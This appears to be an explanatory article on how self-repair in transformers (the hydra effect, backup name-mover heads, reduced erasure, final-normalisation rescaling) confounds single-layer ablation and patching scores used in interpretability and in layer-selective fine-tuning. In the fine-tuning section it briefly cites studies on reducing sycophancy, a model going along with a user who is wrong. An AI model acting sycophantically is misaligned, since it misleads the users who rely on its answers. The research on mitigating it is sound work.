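# Self-repair and the hydra effect as confounders of single-layer causal importance scores

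## What does a causal importance score for one layer measure?

A transformer language model is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It passes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Papers use "layer" both for the pair and for either half of it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, often want to know which layers a behaviour depends on. They usually interfere with one layer while the model runs and measure how much the output changes. That change is the layer's causal importance score, or single-layer score.

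The score is hard to interpret because later layers often change what they contribute when an earlier one is removed, which restores part of the output. Researchers call this self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named the form they found in attention layers after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Self-repair matters in practice because some engineers now use single-layer scores to decide which parts of a model to train.

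### The residual stream and the logits

At every token position the model holds one vector, and each layer changes that vector only by adding to it. In the notation of McGrath and colleagues, the vector at position $t$ after layer $l$ is

$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

where $a_t^l$ is the output of the attention layer and $m_t^l$ the output of the MLP. The starting vector $z_t^0$ is the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. In most designs the MLP takes in the sum that already includes the attention output; a few models run the two in parallel. Interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream, a usage for which McGrath and colleagues point to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Since a layer can only add, it can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding the opposite vector.

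After the last layer $L$, the model converts the sum into one number per vocabulary token, the token's logit:

$$\pi_t = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(z_t^L)\,W_U = \frac{1}{\sigma(z_t^L)}\Big[z_t^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(a_t^l + m_t^l\big)\Big]\,G\,W_U$$

RMSNorm divides the vector by $\sigma$, the root mean square of its entries, and rescales each entry by a learned gain $G$. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then maps the result to one logit per vocabulary token. As long as $\sigma$ stays fixed, each layer adds a separate amount to every logit.

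The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities, which are not sums of the components' contributions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They therefore prefer to score components by a logit difference, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. McGrath and colleagues use the logit of the model's most likely token minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Two scores for the same layer can disagree simply because one research group measured logits and another measured probabilities.

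### Ablation and patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output while the rest of the model runs as usual. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation with its output on another prompt. Zeros are the simplest choice but probably the least faithful, since a zero vector has no special meaning inside the model. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for inspecting reward models (models that grade answers), classes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. Later layers receive a sum unlike those in training, and this mismatch may cause some of the measured damage. Resample ablation stays closer to normal operation but is noisy. McGrath and colleagues drew replacement values from 15 other prompts and found that the effect of a single replacement varied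 a good deal.

Resample ablation is one use of activation patching, which inserts values from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in". To score the MLP of some layer by noising, a researcher would

1. run the model on the Louvre prompt and save that MLP's output;
2. run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris";
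3. run the Colosseum prompt again, overwrite the MLP's output with the saved one, and let all later layers compute from the altered stream;
4. take the fall in the logit difference as the score.

In denoising, the researcher instead saves the MLP's output on the Colosseum prompt, inserts it into the Louvre run, and measures how far the logit difference moves back towards "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise this movement so that 0 means the corrupted result and 1 means full recovery. Both methods control for what the two prompts share, so an MLP that only detects that the sentence is in English will score close to zero, whereas zero-ablating it might make the model answer incorrectly.

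Noising tests whether the model needs the clean value to keep its answer, and denoising tests whether the clean value is enough to restore it. The two tests can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that produces the right answer from two earlier components, A and B. In the table, 1 means a right answer.

| How C works | All clean | Only A clean | Only B clean | All corrupted | Noising score of A | Denoising score of A |
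|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ablation misses A's contribution in the bottom row, where corrupting A alone has no effect because B suffices. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this case to backup heads, which are attention heads that contribute little until another head fails.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the gap between the two scores in general form. Write $Y$ for the output measure, and let its subscripts give the state of the patched component, followed by the state of everything that bypasses it. The noising score equals the denoising score plus an interaction term:

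$$\mathrm{INT} = Y_{\text{clean, clean}} - Y_{\text{clean, corrupt}} - Y_{\text{corrupt, clean}} + Y_{\text{corrupt, corrupt}}$$

For component A, this term is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ in the top row of the table and $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ in the bottom row. Every component of a transformer has such a bypass, because the residual stream carries earlier contributions around it to later layers. The term is zero when the effects of the component and its bypass add, and it tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar.

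### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the best-known denoising procedure, to find where a model recalls facts. The procedure uses three runs. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researcher saves all internal states. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and the model usually no longer gives the correct answer. The restoration run repeats the corrupted run, except that the researcher restores the residual stream at one layer and one token to its clean value. The score for that site is the increase in the probability of "Seattle" over the corrupted run.

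Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring the stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average.

They also measured the MLPs and the attention layers separately. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time and plotted the result near the middle of the window. At the last subject token, the peak effect was 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. The MLP peak is plotted at layer 17 but comes from restoring layers 13 to 22, so it is good evidence that mid-depth MLPs jointly matter for recall, but little evidence about layer 17 alone. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window of layers gives more pronounced peaks than summing the single-layer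 effects. The peaks also depend on the type of corruption. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the subject for a similar one instead of adding noise, the clear MLP peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL nearly disappeared. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

### Patching a layer's output or the whole stream

"Patching a layer" can mean replacing the vector that the layer adds ($a_t^l$ or $m_t^l$) or the entire residual stream after the layer ($z_t^l$). That stream is the embedding plus everything that layers 1 to $l$ have added, so replacing it also overwrites what all earlier layers added at that position.

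The 8.7 points at layer 15 come from restoring the whole stream. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) also restores the whole hidden state at one layer and position, in prompts such as "The capital of Canada is". Such a score does not isolate one layer's work. In the extreme case, restoring the final state at the last token brings back the original prediction in full, as Meng and colleagues note. It would do so even if the last layer had added nothing.

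A high score for a stream state therefore means that the stream at that layer and token holds the information the rest of the model needs. Later layers may still do most of the processing. Meng and colleagues checked this by restoring early states while holding the MLPs at that token to their outputs from the corrupted run. The states at the lowest layers then lost their effect, so their high scores had depended on MLPs in later layers.

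Replacing only the layer's output is narrower, but a denoising score still includes some of the work done by earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 combines the two words into the answer. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its clean output already contains the result of the head's copying. Denoising the head alone restores nothing because "Peace" is still corrupt, whereas noising identifies both components.

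Recent papers differ in which parts of a layer they test. *KUDA* (2026), a method for removing knowledge from language models, traces attention outputs, MLP outputs and whole-layer states separately. *X-Edit* (2026), a method for correcting errors in medical image models, restores only MLP activations. Their scores for layer 12, for example, would not be comparable.

### Direct and total effect

Even when two researchers replace the same vector, they can ask different things about the consequences. McGrath and colleagues state the difference in the language of causal inference. Let $Y$ be the output measure, $u$ the prompt, $Z$ the output of the component, $z$ its normal value and $z'$ the replacement; $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ means forcing a variable to a value. The total effect is

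$$\mathrm{TE} = Y\big(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z')\big) - Y\big(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z)\big)$$

Every later component is free to respond to the change. For the direct effect, the researcher also holds all other components, $M$, at the values $m(u)$ that they take in the intact model:

$$\mathrm{DE} = Y\big(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z',\, M = m(u))\big) - Y\big(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z)\big)$$

In a transformer the direct effect has a simple form. If the researcher replaces an attention output $a_t^l$ with $\tilde a_t^l$ and holds the normalisation factor fixed, all other terms of the sum cancel, and the effect on the logit of token $i$ is

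$$\mathrm{DE} = \left[\frac{\tilde a_t^l - a_t^l}{\sigma(z_t^L)}\,G\,W_U\right]_i$$

With zero ablation, the direct effect is the layer's own contribution to the logit with the sign reversed, so a researcher can calculate it from the intact run without ablating anything. Only components at the last token position have a direct effect. An MLP processing "Space Needle" earlier in the sentence can influence the answer only through attention layers that carry its result forward.

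An ablation score estimates the total effect, because the experimenter alters one component and lets the others run. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit of "Rome". Zeroing it has a direct effect of −2. If later layers relied on its output and also fail, the logit might drop by 3. If they partly compensate, it might drop by only 0.5. The layer's direct contribution in the intact model is the same in both cases, but its score differs by a factor of six.

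Papers use the terms "total effect" and "indirect effect" differently. Meng and colleagues define the total effect as the loss of probability from corrupting the prompt, with no layer altered, and the indirect effect as the gain from restoring a state.

### From scores to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a narrower task. A common economical form is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. Engineers normally add such corrections in every layer. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, instead score all layers first and train only the top few. For each input $x$ they take the token $t^*$ that the untuned model considers most likely, zero the attention output of layer $l$ in one run and its MLP output in another, and add up the changes in probability:

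$$I_l = \operatorname{mean}_x\Big[\,\big|p(t^*|x) - p_{a_l \leftarrow 0}(t^*|x)\big| + \big|p(t^*|x) - p_{m_l \leftarrow 0}(t^*|x)\big|\,\Big]$$

The scoring uses 30 inputs by default and takes about a minute or less on one GPU. In their main experiments, they used 250 inputs on a 28-layer model and trained the eight highest-scoring layers. They report better average accuracy than with LoRA in all layers.

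The score $I_l$ is a total effect under zero ablation, measured in probability. The absolute values discard the sign, so a layer whose removal makes the prediction more confident ranks as high as one whose removal makes it less confident by the same amount. The method never removes a layer's attention and MLP together, and it never removes two layers at once. Using the score to choose which layers to train also assumes, separately from the measurement, that the layers the model's current predictions depend on are the ones worth changing.

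Other methods use the scores more selectively or score components smaller than a layer. Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, teach medical image-and-text models to handle negation ("no pneumonia is seen"), and scale the size of each layer's updates by its causal-tracing score. *X-Edit* picks the top-scoring layers separately for each misclassified image and edits their weights. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) ranks single attention heads by their effect on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user who is wrong, then tunes the top ones and freezes the rest. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) does the same with 32 of 576 heads, and checks the ranking by zeroing the 32 chosen heads together, which gave a sycophantic fraction of 0.43, compared with 0.59 when 32 random heads were zeroed.

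## What happens in the rest of the model when a layer or head is removed?

Attention heads work in parallel inside an attention layer, and the sum of their outputs is the layer's output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a clear early case of self-repair. When they removed the three heads that appeared to produce the answer to a simple language task, the model still answered almost as well.

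### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, on indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

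To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues used path patching. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along routes to the logits that pass through no other attention head. MLPs along those routes could still respond, so the result closely approximates the direct effect. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head, counted from zero), raised the logit difference. Wang and colleagues called these name movers because they attend mainly to the right name and copy it to the output. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, attend in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to.

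They then knocked out all three name movers at once by mean ablation. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template with random names, which keeps the grammar and removes the information about who is who. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found heads that directly influenced the logits but had not stood out before. They called the eight strongest of these "backup name movers".

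These eight spares differ in how they behave in the intact model. Four act much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subject of the clause.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same exchange in more detail in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. That contribution grew step by step as the researchers removed more name movers, whereas the contribution of matched random heads hardly changed.

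The backups' contribution could rise without preserving the answer, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again, this time freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so part of the model's resilience depends on the backups changing their outputs. That loss is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, possibly because other components adjust once the backups are frozen.

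Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Ablating the two groups separately therefore misses almost half of their combined effect on the task.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. They did not establish whether anything similar happens on other tasks.

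### Removing whole attention layers from Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues answered both points with a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model trained without any form of dropout. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. A typical prompt names a subject and a relation, such as Honus Wagner and the sport he plays, and the model has to supply the answer, in this case "baseball".

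"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" compares each attention and MLP layer's direct contribution to the logit of the most likely token with the change in that logit when the layer is resample-ablated, for every prompt.

*The Hydra Effect* reports that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the layer's direct contribution implied. The researchers had expected at least as much damage, because later layers might also suffer from the missing output. The two measurements correlated poorly except in the last layers.

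McGrath and colleagues recalculated the direct contribution of every later layer during each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed far more than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers' contributions stayed almost the same. They call this compensation the hydra effect. Many late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top token, also lowered it less after the ablation, a response the researchers describe as a reduction in erasure.

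Both responses keep the logit from falling, but they imply different things about the ablated layer. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose output is $x + f$, where one component writes $x$ and a later component writes $f$. In the intact model, $x$ equals an input value $u$.

- With erasure, $f = -x$ at all times. The output is 0 whether or not an experimenter removes $x$.
- With a backup, $f = 0$ as long as $x$ is present and $f = u$ once it is missing. The output is $u$ in both cases.

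In the first case, an ablation score of zero fairly measures the net influence of $x$, since the later component had already cancelled its effect. The same score is misleading in the second case, because $x$ produced the whole output of the intact model.

The experiment also gives a total for the compensation. Let $c(a^l)$ and $c(m^l)$ be the direct contributions of attention layer $l$ and MLP $l$ in the intact model, and let $c_k(a^l)$ and $c_k(m^l)$ be their contributions when attention layer $k$ is ablated. The compensatory effect is the sum of all later changes:

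$$\mathrm{CE}_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L}\big[c_k(a^l) - c(a^l)\big] + \sum_{l=k}^{L}\big[c_k(m^l) - c(m^l)\big]$$

The second sum starts at $k$ because the MLP in the same layer comes after the attention. If the ablation removes the layer's contribution completely and the final normalisation stays fixed, the logit changes by

$$-c(a^k) + \mathrm{CE}_k$$

Suppose a layer adds 2 to the logit, and later layers compensate for 70% of that amount when the layer is removed. Their contributions rise by 1.4 in total, so the logit falls by 0.6.

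For each ablated layer, McGrath and colleagues plotted the compensatory effect against the direct contribution across all prompts and fitted a straight line. The fit was poor for early layers, which have large total effects but almost no direct contribution because they act through later layers that use their output. It was also poor for the last layers, which have few layers after them to compensate. The fit was strong for the layers in between and best at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance.

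The 92% figure means that the size of a layer's contribution on a given prompt predicts the size of the response very well, not that later layers restored 92% of the loss. The slope of the line gives the restored share. The slope was below one at every layer past the 13th, so the ablations still lowered the logit. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the hydra effect and the reduced erasure together restored about 70% of the loss.

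The mix of the two responses changes with depth. After an ablation in an early layer, changes in later attention layers matter more. After an ablation at layer 22, changes in later MLPs are a much better predictor, and at layer 23 the compensation comes almost entirely from MLPs erasing less. McGrath and colleagues attribute the 92% to the hydra effect, but by their own breakdown it is mostly evidence of reduced erasure and only weak evidence that one attention layer takes over from another.

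Because the model had no dropout in training, dropout cannot be a necessary cause of self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a small part of what a language model deals with. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed one head at a time and used ordinary text. Their main experiment ran Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of The Pile, its own training data. They define self-repair for a head as

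$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in what the head itself contributes to that logit. They used resample ablation with unrelated text, so the second term is usually close to the head's original contribution with the sign reversed. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

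Averaged over the million tokens, removing many of the heads reduced the model's performance by less than those heads had contributed. Rushing and Nanda then compared models of several families and sizes. Since a head usually matters on few tokens, they kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head contributed most. Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, so the effect is not limited to the removal of whole layers or to tests of factual knowledge. It appeared even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention layer or MLP follows and only the final normalisation can compensate.

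The repair was incomplete, as in Chinchilla, but much less regular. Rushing and Nanda say their data contradict any simple rule, such as later components restoring 70% of every late head's effect. They looked closely at four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. Two heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. For the other two, the head's contribution did not clearly predict the change in the logit, even though one of them often contributed a good deal. On some tokens the later changes exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it.

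These results are noisier than the tight relation at layer 23 of Chinchilla. The Chinchilla experiment removed layers, used short factual prompts and tracked the most likely token, while Rushing and Nanda removed heads, used arbitrary text and tracked the correct token. They expected removing single heads to give cleaner results than removing layers, but it did not. The variety of the text therefore seems a more likely cause of the noise than the size of the ablation. Even a researcher who knows a head's average repair cannot use its ablation score to work out what it contributed on a particular prompt.

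### Redundancy, self-repair and breakage

A model can also keep its answer after an ablation without any later component changing its output. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer and another adds 3, and neither depends on the other. Without the first head, the second still adds enough for the model to answer correctly. This is called passive redundancy, and it differs from self-repair because the second head's output is unchanged.

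The opposite of self-repair occurs when later components needed the missing output and also perform worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, and it makes their measure negative for a head whose contribution was positive. Invented numbers show how the cases differ for a component that adds 2 to the logit:

| Case | Component's own contribution | Change in later components | Change in the logit |
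|---|---|---|---|
| Passive redundancy | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Incomplete self-repair | −2 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Overcompensation | −2 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Downstream breakage | −2 | −1 | −3 |

In the redundant case the logit falls by the full 2, so an ablation score measured in logits reflects the component's entire contribution. A score based on accuracy would be zero because the answer stays correct. Accuracy alone therefore cannot distinguish redundancy from self-repair.

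Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well at the IOI task when they knocked out any single MLP other than the first, but could not do the task at all when they knocked out every MLP after the first. The MLPs may have compensated for one another, or several of them may have been doing similar work. To tell which, an experimenter would have to measure the remaining MLPs during the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did, or freeze them, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads.

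In the IOI task, removing the name mover and backup heads together reduced the logit difference by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. If the two groups contributed independently, the reduction would have been about equal to that sum, so passive redundancy is not enough to explain the results.

The measures of compensation record only the net change across later components. If ablation makes one later component contribute 1 logit more and another contribute 1 logit less because its input is missing, the compensatory effect and the self-repair are both zero. A value near zero can therefore mean that later components barely changed or that several changed a lot in opposite directions.

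### Evidence from newer and larger models

Later work has found that neighbouring layers in most current open model families oppose each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vector that each whole layer adds to the residual stream and the vector from every other layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Over about 100,000 tokens, neighbouring layers averaged around −0.2, with values as low as −0.4. If both vectors are equally long, −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first added. Layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or reinforced each other.

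Patrawala and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. It develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%. When they changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's opposition grew or shrank roughly in proportion.

If the opposition shrinks with its target, removing a layer should also remove much of the next layer's opposition, which would look like reduced erasure in an ablation experiment. It is therefore plausible that current models respond to ablation as Chinchilla did. The evidence is indirect, because Patrawala and colleagues measured directions in the residual stream, which may have little to do with the answer's logit. The pattern was also absent from GPT-2, the family in which Wang and colleagues found the backup heads, so self-repair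 can occur without it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested directly for compensation in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In each model, they identified one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict, then weakened or reversed the signal in those neurons. They measured how this changed the influence of 81 later directions (single neurons and similar small units) on the verdict. Of these, 52 moved so as to offset the intervention, 16 moved along with it, and 13 showed no reliable response.

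Most of the selected units were offsetting, but this is weak evidence about the models as a whole because Ahmad and colleagues selected only directions that write words related to truth and falsity. They also tested only one task at one token. The experiment does show that this kind of compensation occurs in four separately trained model families from 2024. They also argue that the offsetting units already opposed the signal before the intervention, which is relevant to what causes self-repair.

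Whole-layer experiments since 2025 are harder to interpret. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports self-repair in models that make predictions from tables of data. It skips, repeats or swaps layers and tracks performance from one layer to the next. Performance often drops right after the disturbance and recovers in later layers, although in TabPFN(2.5), one of the models, it typically does not recover from early disturbances. The recovery need not be self-repair in the strict sense, because performance could climb again even if the later layers added exactly what they always add.

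The largest model in any of these layer-level experiments is Llama 3.1 70B. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time while the model worked on 10 grade-school maths problems. If $v_l$ is the vector that a later layer $l$ normally adds to the residual stream and $\bar v_l$ the vector it adds after the skip, their measure is the relative change

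$$\frac{\lVert v_l - \bar v_l\rVert}{\lVert v_l\rVert}$$

Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest value over all tokens and problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed many later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers much less but affected the output about as much. They conclude that the late layers make important but mostly independent adjustments to the prediction.

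If so, self-repair should be weak in the second half of this model, since a layer that hardly changes cannot compensate for much. But in Chinchilla, compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, and Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of their models. These results may still be compatible, because a change that is small relative to the whole vector can have a large effect on the answer's logit if it lies mostly in that logit's direction. Csordás and colleagues did not separate out that direction, so the large changes after early skips could also be repair, breakage or both.

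Self-repair is well established in small and mid-sized open models, across several families and on ordinary text. Its size after a whole layer is removed is much less certain. Of these experiments, only the one on Chinchilla 7B added up how much of a layer's lost contribution the later layers restored, and it covered one model and one kind of prompt. There is no comparable figure for Llama 3.1 70B, and none of the experiments examined the leading commercial models, whose weights are not public. The 70% figure from Chinchilla is therefore a reason to expect substantial compensation in a current model, but an engineer could not use it to correct that model's layer scores.

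## What produces the compensation?

An ablation leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any compensation must come from how later components respond when an earlier output is missing. Researchers have described three such responses. The final normalisation amplifies what is left, components that were cancelling the missing output cancel less, and backup heads perform the removed component's function. Researchers disagree about whether the second and third are distinct.

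### Normalisation amplifies what remains

Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by $\sigma$, which is proportional to the stream's norm. If an ablation reduces the norm, the model divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution has a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda derived the size of this effect for the simplest case, a head in the last layer of a model that runs attention and MLP in parallel, so that no component comes after the head.

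Let $r$ be the final stream and $w$ the direction in it that raises the correct token's logit, so that the logit is $r \cdot w / \sigma$. The ablation adds $\Delta h$, the replacement output minus the original one, and changes $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$. The new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r + \Delta h)\cdot w}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\big(\text{logit} + \Delta\mathrm{DE}\big)$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE} = \Delta h \cdot w / \sigma$ is the change in the head's own contribution at the original scale. Subtracting the original logit gives

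$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

The first term multiplies the whole logit, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution, so a small rescaling can restore a large share of what the logit loses. Suppose the logit is 12 and the head contributes 0.5. If zeroing the head makes $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.24 - 0.51 = -0.27$, so the rescaling recovers almost half of the 0.5 lost. With a ratio of 1.05, the change is $0.60 - 0.525 = +0.075$, so removing a helpful head raises the logit. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases when they zeroed a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, where only the normalisation could have caused them.

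The stream tends to shorten because components often write in similar directions. If $h$ is the head's output and $q$ the rest of the stream, then

$$\lVert r \rVert^2 = \lVert q \rVert^2 + 2\,q\cdot h + \lVert h \rVert^2$$

Zeroing the head removes the last two terms, which shortens the stream unless $q$ points strongly enough against $h$. Replacing the head's output with one from another prompt adds some length back, but the new output is unlikely to align with the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda measured the scaling factor on the 2% of tokens where head 11.2 of Pythia-160M contributed most. It fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

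Three research groups have estimated how much normalisation matters, with results that look contradictory:

| Study | Intervention | Quantity measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample-ablate one head | Effect of the final rescaling, as a share of the head's direct effect | About 30% on average |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swap the signal in one or two neurons for its opposite | Effect of the final rescaling, as a share of the change in one later neuron's contribution | At most 4.5% |
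| Gong and colleagues | Zero three name movers | Growth in the backups' importance that remains with all normalisation factors frozen | 81% |

The 30% figure is the least precise. The ratio becomes very large on tokens where a head's direct effect is close to zero, so Rushing and Nanda kept only the tokens with the largest direct effects and capped each percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging. They say that, because of the cap, the figure could partly mean that normalisation outweighs the head's whole contribution on 30% of tokens. They offer the number as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a measurement of its size. In one place they also describe it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If later changes restore half of a head's effect, 30% of the effect is 60% of the repair.

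Ahmad and colleagues tested how much of the change in a neuron's contribution rescaling alone could explain. If a neuron contributes $E^0$ to the answer in the intact model and the normalisation multiplies all contributions by $g$, rescaling changes the neuron's contribution by $(g-1)E^0$. They checked one strongly responding neuron in each of three models. The neuron in Qwen2.5-7B contributed −2.86 in the intact model. Under an intervention four times as strong as a full swap, $g$ was 0.89, so rescaling would have raised the contribution by 0.31. It actually rose by 6.94, so rescaling explains 4.5% of the change. The contribution also changed sign, which multiplication by a positive number cannot do. At the strength of a full swap, rescaling never explained more than 0.6% of the change.

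This estimate leaves out most of what Rushing and Nanda measured. A 2% rescaling hardly affects a single neuron's contribution, but it adds 0.24 to a logit of 12. A swap also inserts a new signal instead of deleting one, and it can increase the residual stream's norm. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not carry over to deletions.

Gong and colleagues did use deletion, measuring how much more the output changed when they removed a backup head after removing the name movers than when they removed it from the intact model. When they froze the normalisation factors throughout the network, the eight backups kept 81% of this increase, so about a fifth of it depended on rescaling. The average increase for the other heads fell from about zero to below zero, which made the backups easier to pick out. Normalisation can therefore explain a good part of the change in a logit but little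 of what particular later components do.

### Components that were cancelling the output cancel less

Rushing and Nanda illustrate the release of erasure with two components. An early component P adds 1 to a logit, and a later component N, which responds to P, subtracts 0.7, so together they add 0.3. Zeroing P also reduces N's output to zero, so the logit falls by only 0.3 although P's direct effect was 1. The 0.7 difference counts as self-repair even though N contributes nothing after the ablation.

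Compensation requires N to respond to P. If a third component drove both, N would keep subtracting 0.7 after P was ablated, and the logit would fall by the full 1. The two cases look the same in the intact model because both show one positive and one negative contribution.

McGrath and colleagues found released erasure in whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons by resample-ablating head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, just before the final MLP. They took the 2% of tokens on which that MLP compensated most and, for each token, found the neuron that contributed most to the compensation. In most cases this neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. The MLP as a whole nearly always raised the correct token's logit on these tokens, often strongly, so measuring only the layer's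 total would have missed the erasure inside it.

A few neurons produce much of this compensation. The final MLP of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet when Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head, the neuron that responded most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons compensate depends on the text. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens.

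Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 60% of the neurons in the final MLP barely change after an ablation, while the other 40% change by small amounts that largely cancel out. In Llama-7B, only the strongest neuron was an erasure neuron on average, so anti-erasure cannot fully explain the compensation even within one MLP.

Attention heads can erase too. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that lower the right name's logit in the IOI task. In that task, the process runs as follows:

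1. The name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream.
2. Head 10.7 responds to this developing prediction by attending to "Mary" in the prompt.
3. The head subtracts from the logit of "Mary".

Without the name movers, the prediction in the first step is weaker, so the head attends less to the name and subtracts less from its logit. This offsets part of the logit lost by removing the name movers.

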